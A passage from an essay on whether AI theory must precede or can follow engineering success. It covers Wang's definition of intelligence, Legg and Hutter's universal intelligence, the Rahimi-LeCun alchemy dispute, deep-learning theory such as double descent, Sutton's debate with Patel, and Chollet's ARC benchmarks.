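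The mountain metaphor is weaker than the argument because a surveyor can combine many views of a mountain into one map, and some researchers have proposed a similar "atlas of intelligence". Wang has better evidence in the history of attempts to build integrated AI systems, where connecting the components proved harder than building them. He attributes this mainly to the components' incompatible assumptions.

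### Choosing a definition

If no definition is wrong, researchers need some other way to choose among them. Wang borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed them in 1950 while seeking to replace the everyday idea of probability with a precise one.

A definition should be similar to ordinary usage. One that excludes the average person is about something other than intelligence, and one that includes every sorting program is too broad. It should be exact enough to draw a boundary, so defining intelligence in terms of "mind" or "thinking" doesn't help, because those words would then need defining. It should be fruitful, which for Wang means it gives a project a clear goal, guides its design, and helps with existing problems. It should also be simple because simple concepts are easier to use, though Wang does not think simplicity makes a definition more likely to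 be true.

These requirements often conflict, and Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights. Two people can therefore accept all four requirements, agree on how well each definition meets them, and still choose differently.

Fruitfulness also looks much like a test by results. A supporter of deep learning could say that predicting the next word was a crude goal, but that no other goal in AI has been as fruitful. Wang means something narrower, and a reader can partly judge it in advance by checking whether a definition gives a designer any guidance. But someone has to follow the guidance and look at the results to find out whether it is good. Wang comes close to admitting this at the end of the article. He hopes that the different research fields now called "AI" will eventually get their own names, and thinks this will probably happen when one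 working definition "has shown undeniable success".

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's definition. In one, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin agree that the definition captures many key components of intelligence but suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. They argue that this would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts, and to the part of deep reinforcement learning that aims at general intelligence.

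This suggestion addresses an odd feature of Wang's definition, which treats adaptation as an attempt. A system that adjusts to its past experience is adapting even if the adjustment makes things worse. Wang has a reason for this. A farmer who plants according to 20 years of weather records and then loses the crop to a freak frost has not been stupid. But if the farmer lost every crop for 20 years, we would start to doubt his or her judgement, however reasonable each decision had looked. Over a long enough period, success is much of the evidence that anyone is adapting well, so Crosby and Shevlin's amendment seems right.

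Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines only intelligence, not AI, and is really offering a theory of what intelligence is. Rapaport would define AI as computational cognition. If Rapaport is right that Wang is offering a theory, it could be false, and evidence about people, animals and machines would bear on it, whereas no experiment can refute a working definition, because it is a choice of goal.

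Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, praises Wang's article but, as the title indicates, wants a definition that includes more. A broader definition would probably fit common usage better, but it would rule out less, and Wang chose his partly for what it rules out. He says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", so by his definition a conventional program has no intelligence, however useful it is.

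### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went much further than Crosby and Shevlin and defined intelligence entirely by success. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that determines, possibly with some randomness, what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.

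$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more, as simpler explanations do in AIXI. The agent's score, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score 1/32, or about 0.03. An all-rounder that earned half the reward everywhere would score

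$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{32}\right) \approx 0.20.$$

The real sum covers infinitely many environments, but it treats specialists in the same way. Deep Blue would get a very low score however well it played, because chess is only one environment and takes many bits to describe.

The formula is a good example of what foundational work can achieve. It defines "general" precisely and makes intelligence a matter of degree. Because it doesn't refer to brains or people, it could apply to an animal or an alien. AIXI gets the highest possible score, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that it is an ideal agent. People who disagree with the definition can say exactly which part they reject.

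Wang objects that Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out the agent's own computing time and memory, so an agent loses no points for checking every possibility before it moves. Legg and Hutter left resource limits out deliberately. They argued that adding them to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied. He adds that people don't usually consider trying every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem, yet that is basically what AIXI does. François Chollet, whose work inspired the ARC tests, also makes efficiency central to his definition, though he means efficiency in acquiring skills.

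Another of Wang's objections is less convincing. He says that if the environment follows a computable probability distribution, the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. But in Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done. For example, an agent that burns down a forest will find no wood there later. The agent can't change the rule that determines these responses, but that is a much weaker restriction than the one Wang describes.

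No computer can calculate the score exactly. To be certain of $K(\mu)$, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those programs run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. A tester can instead estimate the complexities, sample a limited number of environments, and stop each test after a set time, but then people can dispute the choice of sample and time limit.

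Bennett's objection to AIXI applies here too, since the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On a machine where a single bit specified chess, chess would have a weight of 1/2, and Deep Blue would be rated highly intelligent. A person has to choose the machine, so the rating still depends on human opinion, even though the formula has no term for it.

### The charge of theoretical nihilism

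No computer can run AIXI, and Wang attributes this to a fault in the theory rather than to the nature of intelligence. Human minds exist, so intelligence is physically possible, and he sees no reason to generalise the idea into something physically impossible.

Wang's complaint comes from three criteria in his chapter of the 2012 book. He holds that a theory of AI should be correct, concrete and compact. A correct theory agrees with the evidence about the human mind, at least in the respects it treats as essential. A concrete theory gives people usable instructions for building a machine. A compact theory derives its conclusions from a few ideas. Wang suggests thinking of a theory's overall merit as the product of its three scores, so a terrible score on one criterion can make a theory useless even if it is excellent on the other two.

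By these standards, AIXI is compact but not concrete. An accurate model of the brain could be correct without being compact. Wang also criticizes cognitive architectures that collect separate functions from psychology. Without a few principles to connect the functions, he says, such a theory looks like "a grab bag of ideas", and its designers will have no way to choose between ideas that conflict.

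The Chinchilla scaling law is a test of the criteria themselves, because it meets only some of them. It is compact, and it was concrete enough for engineers to use when deciding how to divide their computing power. But it could not count as a correct theory of intelligence in Wang's sense, because it has nothing to do with the human mind. Wang would call it a useful theory of something other than intelligence. Many deep-learning researchers would not object, since they wanted to build better models and the law helped them do it.

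He thinks that most of the field has given up on finding a theory of intelligence, an attitude he calls "theoretical nihilism". He says that researchers facing a hard problem borrow theories developed for other problems, or rely on intuition and hope that technical tricks will solve or avoid the theoretical questions. He lists their reasons. Some say that intelligence is too complicated for a good theory, others that logic or probability theory already provides everything they need, and others that a theory will come at the end of the research. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, used "intelligence" to name the problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. That definition makes a theory of intelligence impossible, because anything we explained would stop counting as intelligence.

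The charge of nihilism fits some of these people better than others. It hardly fits someone who expects theory to come late and is working toward one, as Simon and colleagues are when they try to explain how neural networks learn. But such an explanation would not necessarily include an account of what intelligence is, so Wang could accept all of it and still think the field had neglected his question.

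### The performance gap

The most obvious objection to putting theory first is that the resulting systems have not performed as well as deep learning. AIXI cannot be run, and NARS can do far fewer kinds of tasks than a current LLM.

Wang replies that he never meant NARS to compete on skills. Like a baby, it starts with almost none and has to acquire them through experience. He advises against using it for any application where the designer already has an efficient method. In the 2006 paper, he went further and claimed that a conventional algorithm always gives a better solution than an AI system when one is available and affordable. On this view, intelligence is for problems where no such algorithm can be used, so losing to a chess program does not count against NARS.

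That was a fair answer to Deep Blue. It works less well against language models, because they are best known for tasks that nobody has a conventional algorithm for, such as answering an unexpected question in ordinary language. They also achieve one of Wang's goals for NARS, since a single network handles many different functions. Developers achieved this mostly by scaling, without first working out what the functions have in common.

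Wang's better reply is that performance measures the wrong thing. He distinguishes what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and proposes to measure intelligence by how much and how fast a system's abilities change over time. This gives theory-first systems a contest that they could in principle win or lose. In the 2019 article, Wang wrote that deep learning is not easily applicable when data arrives piece by piece and the system has to learn in real time. Astra's success at unfamiliar games weakens that claim but does not refute it, because the games are short and involve no time pressure.

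A fairer test of Wang's definition would run for months on a fixed computing budget. New kinds of task would keep arriving, some with deadlines, and some of what the system had learned would stop being true. If NARS adapted better than an LLM agent, its supporters would have a strong answer to critics who cite the performance gap. If it did worse, they could no longer say that those critics had been measuring the wrong thing.

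In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang writes that a decisive test between theories is unlikely in complex domains, and that successes and failures are often temporary. The history of computer chess supports the second point. But patience is harder to justify as a programme ages, and Wang published his definition of intelligence in 1995. NARS has had far less money and computing power than deep learning, which excuses some of the gap in results. It is hard to know how much without giving NARS more of both, and its backers would have to win that support before they had the results.

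The same book gives experiments an important role. Wang describes AI as a platform for testing theories of intelligence. If a theory is concrete enough, people can build exactly the kind of system that counts as intelligent under it. If they built one from Wang's own theory, and it adapted just as he had specified but still struck nearly everyone as unintelligent, the experiment would show that his definition fails Carnap's requirement of similarity to ordinary usage.

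## The case that theory can follow success

Many researchers expect engineers to get ahead of theorists for a while, and a working system that nobody understands does not trouble them much. They think theory can come after success, though they do not think success alone settles the dispute. The theory should then explain why the system works, correct some of what its builders believed, and let them do things they would not have found by trial and error.

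### The alchemy dispute

The best-known argument over this view began in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award for an older paper on kernel machines, learning methods with much clearer mathematics than neural networks. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He received a 40-second ovation, according to Matthew Hutson's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018).

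Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy was partly a compliment. Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, and machine-learning researchers had built programs that beat people at Go. But alchemists also thought they could turn base metals into gold. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes Rahimi's worry that machine-learning systems were starting to govern healthcare and public debate. He wanted them "built on top of verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

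The next day, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering artefacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", giving as examples the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and data communication, and the computer. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't take up a complicated one until it has practical importance.

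LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks often worked, because nobody could prove that training one would reach a good solution. They had turned to methods that came with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. He wrote that blaming engineers for the missing theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", and that if Rahimi wanted a theory of deep learning, he should work on one.

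Rahimi replied within hours, in a softer tone, that he was asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun said he liked simple theorems too, but doubted that there would be simple theorems specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

The following week, Recht and Rahimi's *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) explained that by rigour they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks, and they wanted controlled experiments like those in physics. They also withdrew one of their examples of unstable training, because a colleague had traced the problem to a bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, causing a division by zero. The colleague had done on a small scale what they were asking for, by finding the cause of a failure instead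 of trying changes until it went away.

By then the two sides agreed on most points, but they differed on how far good results justify using a method that theory does not yet explain. Recht and Rahimi called "because it worked" a justification of last resort, whereas LeCun was content to use a method that worked while theorists worked out why.

For AGI, the more important difference between their analogies is whether the practitioners' goal was possible. Practice came before theory in both alchemy and steam power. But chemists kept the alchemists' glass and metals and gave up on making gold, while thermodynamics confirmed that engine builders had been pursuing something possible. Someone who accepts LeCun's account of the order of events still can't tell whether a mature theory of deep learning would support the hope of reaching AGI by scaling or lead researchers to give it up.

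### What the steam engine gained from theory

LeCun's "almost always" is too strong. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that physicists' theories came before spaceflight and semiconductors. Some of LeCun's examples are also weak. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Radio did come before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves about 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, so the order depends on which theory one counts.

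The steam engine is a much better example. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved them in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824. In its modern form, his central result is that no engine can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into work:

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

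with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 30°C (303 K) can convert at most 19% of the heat. With the boiler at 200°C, the limit rises to 36%.

Engine builders already knew from experience that high-pressure engines, which run hotter, burned less coal. They couldn't learn from experience how much improvement remained, or whether replacing steam with another fluid would get around the limit. Both answers follow from the formula, and the second is no, because the fluid doesn't appear in it. The same reasoning, applied to an engine run in reverse, gives the least work a refrigerator needs. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's analysis when he designed his engine in the 1890s. He had to give up the ideal cycle he first planned and spend years on trial and error. But by 1897 he had an engine that turned about a quarter of its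 fuel's energy into work, more than the steam engines of the day.

Theory can mislead too. Isaac Newton concluded from his work on colour that telescope lenses would always produce coloured fringes, but opticians in the next century nearly eliminated them by combining two kinds of glass. This supports LeCun's warning against abandoning a method on theoretical grounds.

However, Watt's work supports Rahimi and Recht. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, Watt measured how much steam it used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after every stroke, so he added a separate condenser to keep the cylinder hot. He had no theory of thermodynamics, but he ran careful experiments to find out why the engine wasted so much steam.

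### How deep learning advances without explanations

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this dispute more precisely by dividing rigour into three kinds. Conceptual rigour means being clear about basic terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge, so that researchers can reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigour means making sure a system performs reliably in use. For example, a hospital that wants software to read X-rays needs conceptual rigour to decide what counts as a correct reading, epistemic rigour to know why the software succeeds and when it will fail, and operational rigour to test it, monitor it and keep its error rate down.

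In Nguyen's account, the balance between epistemic and operational rigour has changed over the history of AI. People could trace each step of a symbolic program, which gave the field strong epistemic rigour, but the programs performed badly outside constrained settings. The statisticians who developed machine learning before deep learning chose models simple enough to prove things about. In deep learning, operational rigour dominates, and Nguyen writes that it "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it". An aeronautical engineer tests an aircraft partly to confirm that it behaves as theory requires, but a deep-learning engineer often has no such theory.

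The substitution works because the measure used to judge a system is also the target used to improve it. During training, the computer adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Between training runs, researchers try changes to the method and keep those that raise the benchmark score. Neither process requires anyone to know why a change helped. By contrast, an engineer who learns from a gauge that a bridge beam is under too much strain still has to work out how to redesign it, and medical researchers can't try thousands of arbitrary variants of a drug on patients.

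Nguyen says this arrangement has no clear analogue in many other fields. Animal breeding comes close. Farmers measured how much milk their cows gave and bred from the best ones long before anyone knew about genes. They made great progress, and genetics later helped breeders make more. Selecting hard for milk also caused fertility problems, because breeders weren't measuring fertility.

Scaling has made explanations seem less urgent. Once a laboratory can forecast how a network will improve with more computing power, paying for that power looks safer than paying someone to work out why the network learns. Deep-learning theorists also struggle to keep up because their field keeps replacing the systems they study, and each generation brings new abilities and failures to explain.

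### The emerging theory

Nguyen cites Simon and colleagues, who offer five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning may nonetheless be emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to describe training through averages and other broad statistics, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule.

Theorists can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. If they remove the nonlinear steps from a network, for example, they can show that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Real networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

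Other results describe an idealised network with infinitely many units in each layer. Depending on how the theorist scales the starting parameters, the network either learns new internal features or fits the data while its features hardly change. Networks of ordinary size show both behaviours.

Experimenters have also found simple numerical regularities, including scaling laws. A less famous one concerns the learning rate, $\eta$. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, with curvature $\lambda$, each training step multiplies the distance $w$ from the bottom by a fixed amount:

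$$w \rightarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w.$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, that happens above a curvature of 200. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at once, the highest curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. It stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain why it climbs in realistic networks.

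The other two lines of evidence are that theorists have learned how some training settings work and that different networks often learn similar things. For example, two image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Such similarity suggests a simple common cause.

This is much more than alchemists had, but it is still a collection of partial results. Nobody can reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the network's design, or explain why certain training algorithms consistently beat simpler ones on language models. Simon and colleagues list ten such open problems, which they expect theorists to solve within a decade.

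They also have a good answer to LeCun's doubts about simple theorems. Engineers can't write down the path of a turbulent fluid, but they can predict whether a flow will be turbulent from its Reynolds number, which they calculate from the fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of the pipe. A theory of deep learning could likewise be useful without predicting everything a network will do.

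### Choosing settings in advance

The best practical result so far is a method for choosing the settings of a large network by experimenting on a small one. Engineers have to set the learning rate, the size of the random starting parameters and much else before training begins. They usually try many combinations, which is too expensive with the largest networks. Copying the settings from a small network avoids this expense but is unreliable. In one image-recognition experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width (the number of units in each hidden layer) grew from 256 to 8,192.

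They explain the problem with a very simple network. It multiplies its input $x$ by $n$ numbers $u_i$, multiplies each result by another number $v_i$, and adds everything up:

$$f(x) = x\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i.$$

In the standard setup, the $u_i$ start at a typical size of 1 and the $v_i$ at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to each $u_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. In a wide network, the largest change in the output is

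$$\theta x\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2 \approx n\theta x.$$

A network 32 times as wide therefore jumps about 32 times as far. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ would prevent the jump, but then the $u_i$ would hardly change, and the first layer would stop learning.

The solution is to treat the layers differently. The engineer starts the $v_i$ at about $1/n$, divides their learning rate by $n$, and multiplies the learning rate of the $u_i$ by $n$. Each layer then changes the output by about $\theta x$, however wide the network is. Yang and colleagues worked out similar rules for the networks people use in practice. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

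The method doesn't work for settings meant to prevent overfitting. With this method, too, practice is somewhat ahead of theory. Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence that it works when a network gets deeper instead of wider, and Simon and colleagues add that the proof concerns networks of unlimited width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic sizes.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, accepts this method as the notable exception in a field that has mostly explained what people already knew. But the reviewer objects that one could find the same rules by experiment or with simple toy models, and reports that engineers who work on LLMs have not found academic theory useful. The objection about toy models is weak, because the network above is a toy model, and if it gives engineers the right rule for a real network, it has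 done what a theory should do. The engineers' testimony is stronger evidence against theory, though it comes from private conversations, and a theory's influence is easy to miss once its results are standard practice.

### Explaining double descent

Theorists have also explained a surprise called double descent, in which a model's error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again as the model grows. In the classical view in statistics, the error should only fall and then rise, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its data and one with too many fits the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall a second time after peaking at the point where the model has barely enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

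Suppose a model has one training example, with an input of 0.1 and a measured output of 1 that is mostly noise. If the model multiplies the input by a single weight, that weight must be 10 to fit the example. The model will then predict 10 for a new input of 1, which magnifies the noise tenfold.

If the model has a second weight, attached to another feature of the same example that equals 1, it needs $0.1w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in proportion to their features. Starting from zero, it arrives at about 0.10 and 0.99, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. This fit is much less extreme than the one without the extra weight.

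The same thing happens on a larger scale. For linear regression on $N$ examples with $p$ independent, normally distributed features, the expected error from fitting noise, in multiples of the noise variance, is

$$\frac{p}{N-p-1}\ \text{ if } p < N-1, \qquad \frac{N}{p-N-1}\ \text{ if } p > N+1.$$

With 100 examples, that gives:

| Number of weights | Error from fitting noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
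| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Adding weights doesn't always help, because the total error also includes whatever part of the true pattern the model misses. But the formula shows that a bigger model doesn't have to fit more noise. It also implies that more data can make a model worse, which few people would have guessed. For a model with 110 weights, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the error due to fitting noise from 0.85 to 11.

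It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Simon and colleagues note that double descent also appears in linearised networks, simplified versions whose output is a linear function of their parameters. Unlike real networks, these don't learn new features, and it is still an open question whether deep networks generally favour simple solutions in some precise sense.

Training a linearised network amounts to using a kernel machine, the kind of method for which Rahimi and Recht won their award. LeCun had listed kernel methods among those that people preferred because they could prove things about them. He may have been right that researchers neglected neural networks for too long, but the work on kernel methods later helped to explain those networks.

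### Whether anyone will still want the explanation

Theory can only follow success if someone funds it or cares enough to do it. David Chapman complains in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that competing on benchmarks "encourages atheoretical tinkering, rather than science". A typical paper reports what percentage of answers a certain kind of network got right. Chapman argues that this is an isolated fact unless the researchers vary both the program and the task to find out where the improvement came from. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) quotes François Chollet making a similar complaint about "folklore and magic spells". Simon and colleagues advise young theorists to set benchmarks aside, but warn that this may mean going against the prevailing trend in academia.

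The usual reply is that people who rely on a system need to know when it will fail, which tests can't always show. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Testing them on another million pictures of cows in fields would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to suspect that the networks were using the background, which required some idea of how they worked.

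Cryptography is a stronger example. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the field before its modern theory to alchemy. The designer of a cipher can test it against every known attack and still not know whether it will resist a new one.

Explanations also affect whether people can use results to choose between approaches. Nguyen points out that comparisons between algorithms depend heavily on their settings. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with the standard setup, wider networks sometimes did worse than narrower ones, which could have persuaded someone that extra width was not worthwhile. A badly chosen learning-rate schedule had likewise misled Kaplan and colleagues about model size. People who want to choose the best-performing approach therefore need enough theory to know whether each one was tested under suitable conditions.

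People are likely to keep looking for explanations where ignorance costs them money. Coal bills gave engine builders a reason to care about efficiency, and AI laboratories have a similar reason to care about training settings, since a failed run wastes a great deal of computing power. Nguyen thinks alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the right goals, will also require understanding. But a company can profit from knowing the right learning rate without knowing what intelligence is, so the theory that follows deep learning may explain training much better than it explains intelligence.

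## Whether the rivals agree on what success would be

AGI has no equivalent of the rules of chess, which both sides had accepted before Deep Blue played Kasparov and which settled who won. People who disagree about how to build AGI often also disagree about what would count as having built it, so a result that looks decisive to one of them can look irrelevant to another.

### Sutton on language models

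In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton explained why he thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point for AGI. Patel argued the other side, and the two repeatedly drew opposite conclusions from the same examples.

Sutton calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He likes the definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A reinforcement learner's goal is to get reward, so it has a standard for judging its own actions. An LLM learns to write what a person would probably write. Sutton argues that it has no right thing to say, because it has no goal that would make one reply better than another.

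Patel suggested that LLMs do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that predicting a token does nothing to influence it, and that a real goal has to involve changing the world.

Patel then pointed out that developers now give LLMs further training by reinforcement learning, and that LLMs had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that a model trained this way must have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton answered that "the math problems are different". He said that working out what follows from mathematical assumptions is a kind of planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it. He accepted that a system looking for a proof can have a goal.

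That concession implies that an LLM that has learned to find proofs has some intelligence, at least within mathematics, because Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. But his distinction means that better mathematics won't change his mind about other fields. A year after the interview, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by an internal model, that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society counted the proof as relevant evidence about how capable OpenAI's systems were becoming. Someone who shares Sutton's view can admire the proof and still say that it came from the one field where an agent doesn't need experience of the world.

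Other parts of the disagreement are easier to test. Patel thinks LLMs must have built a model of the world to predict so much text. Sutton thinks they have only modelled people, who have models of the world. If you ask an LLM what a user will say next, it will answer, but Sutton doesn't count this as a prediction, because the LLM will not be surprised if the user says something else and will not change as a result.

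The ARC-AGI-3 games are good evidence on this point, because a player has to learn each one by trying things. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on a freely available LLM that plays a few moves at a time to test its guesses about the rules, and records which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the network on the test games, yet the system changes what it does when a guess fails. If Sutton meant that LLMs can't adjust to unexpected events at all, he was wrong.

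Sutton could reply that the system only changed its notes. In the interview, he said that what a continual learner picks up should go into the network's weights (its adjustable parameters). But an employer doesn't care where a worker stores a lesson, as long as the worker learns it. It matters more whether notes can hold everything that someone picks up over months in a job. Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent all of it in advance, so the agent has to learn about its own clients and colleagues as it goes. Patel agrees, and says that LLMs at the time lacked this ability, but he doesn't see why developers couldn't add it.

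Sutton admits that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but says that in practice it has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers get locked into their first approach. He predicts the same for LLMs, and he will have been wrong if the best systems for learning from experience turn out to have been developed from them.

The two men also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn a great deal by imitation. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to copy, and that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that no squirrel has been to the moon. He described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so the young have to copy their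 elders. Sutton accepted this account, but called such learning "a small thing" on top of trial and error.

By that point they mostly agreed about the seal hunters, but they disagreed about which part of a hunter's mind deserves more attention, the shared part or the distinctively human part. No experiment can settle that. Wang describes this kind of choice when he says that different definitions of intelligence abstract different things from the human mind.

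### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Sutton also complained that LLMs are "not a good way to do science", because nobody knows exactly what is in their training data. When one solves a problem, it may have generalised, or its training data may have included something very similar.

François Chollet had tried to deal with this difficulty six years earlier, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people speak Portuguese equally well, but one grew up speaking Spanish and took lessons for five years, while the other grew up speaking Japanese and took lessons for one year. The second person learned Portuguese more efficiently.

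Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and many ways of learning them. At its centre is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training does not reveal. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet expresses all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its ratio is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and it learned a quarter as efficiently as the first.

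As with Legg and Hutter's formula, no computer can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet therefore designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, in which built-in knowledge or extra training data would not easily produce skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. In one puzzle, every shape with a hole might turn red. The player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the player needs only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games.

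AI systems have improved very quickly on both of the later versions:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | End of 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Every leading model | Under 1% |
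| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |

The competition entries run without internet access on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize a year later. Frieder's system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for 12 hours, so a high score does not require a company's huge data centre.

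However, the scores leave out much of what Chollet's definition covers. ARC's designers control what knowledge the puzzles require, but not what a system has already studied. An LLM has read far more text than any person could, and its developers may also have trained it on large numbers of similar puzzles. Any relevant training belongs in the denominator of Chollet's ratio, but the score isn't adjusted for it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost of answering each task, not against how much the system needed to learn first.

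Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, that scored 44% on the first version of ARC and 7% on the second. Vakde argues that nobody has come close to solving ARC if the aim is to learn from little data. That aim is a fair reading of Chollet's definition, but the leaderboard gives developers little reason to pursue it.

Supporters of symbolic AI have entered the same contest. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. The paper reports that this roughly matches the three best competition entries of 2025, which cost over 5,000 times as much per task. Those entries, however, faced a different, private set of puzzles. Combining the program with the previous year's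 winning neural network raised the score to 31.53%. So some researchers on both sides accept ARC as a test, but they could still disagree about how many points a saving in cost is worth.

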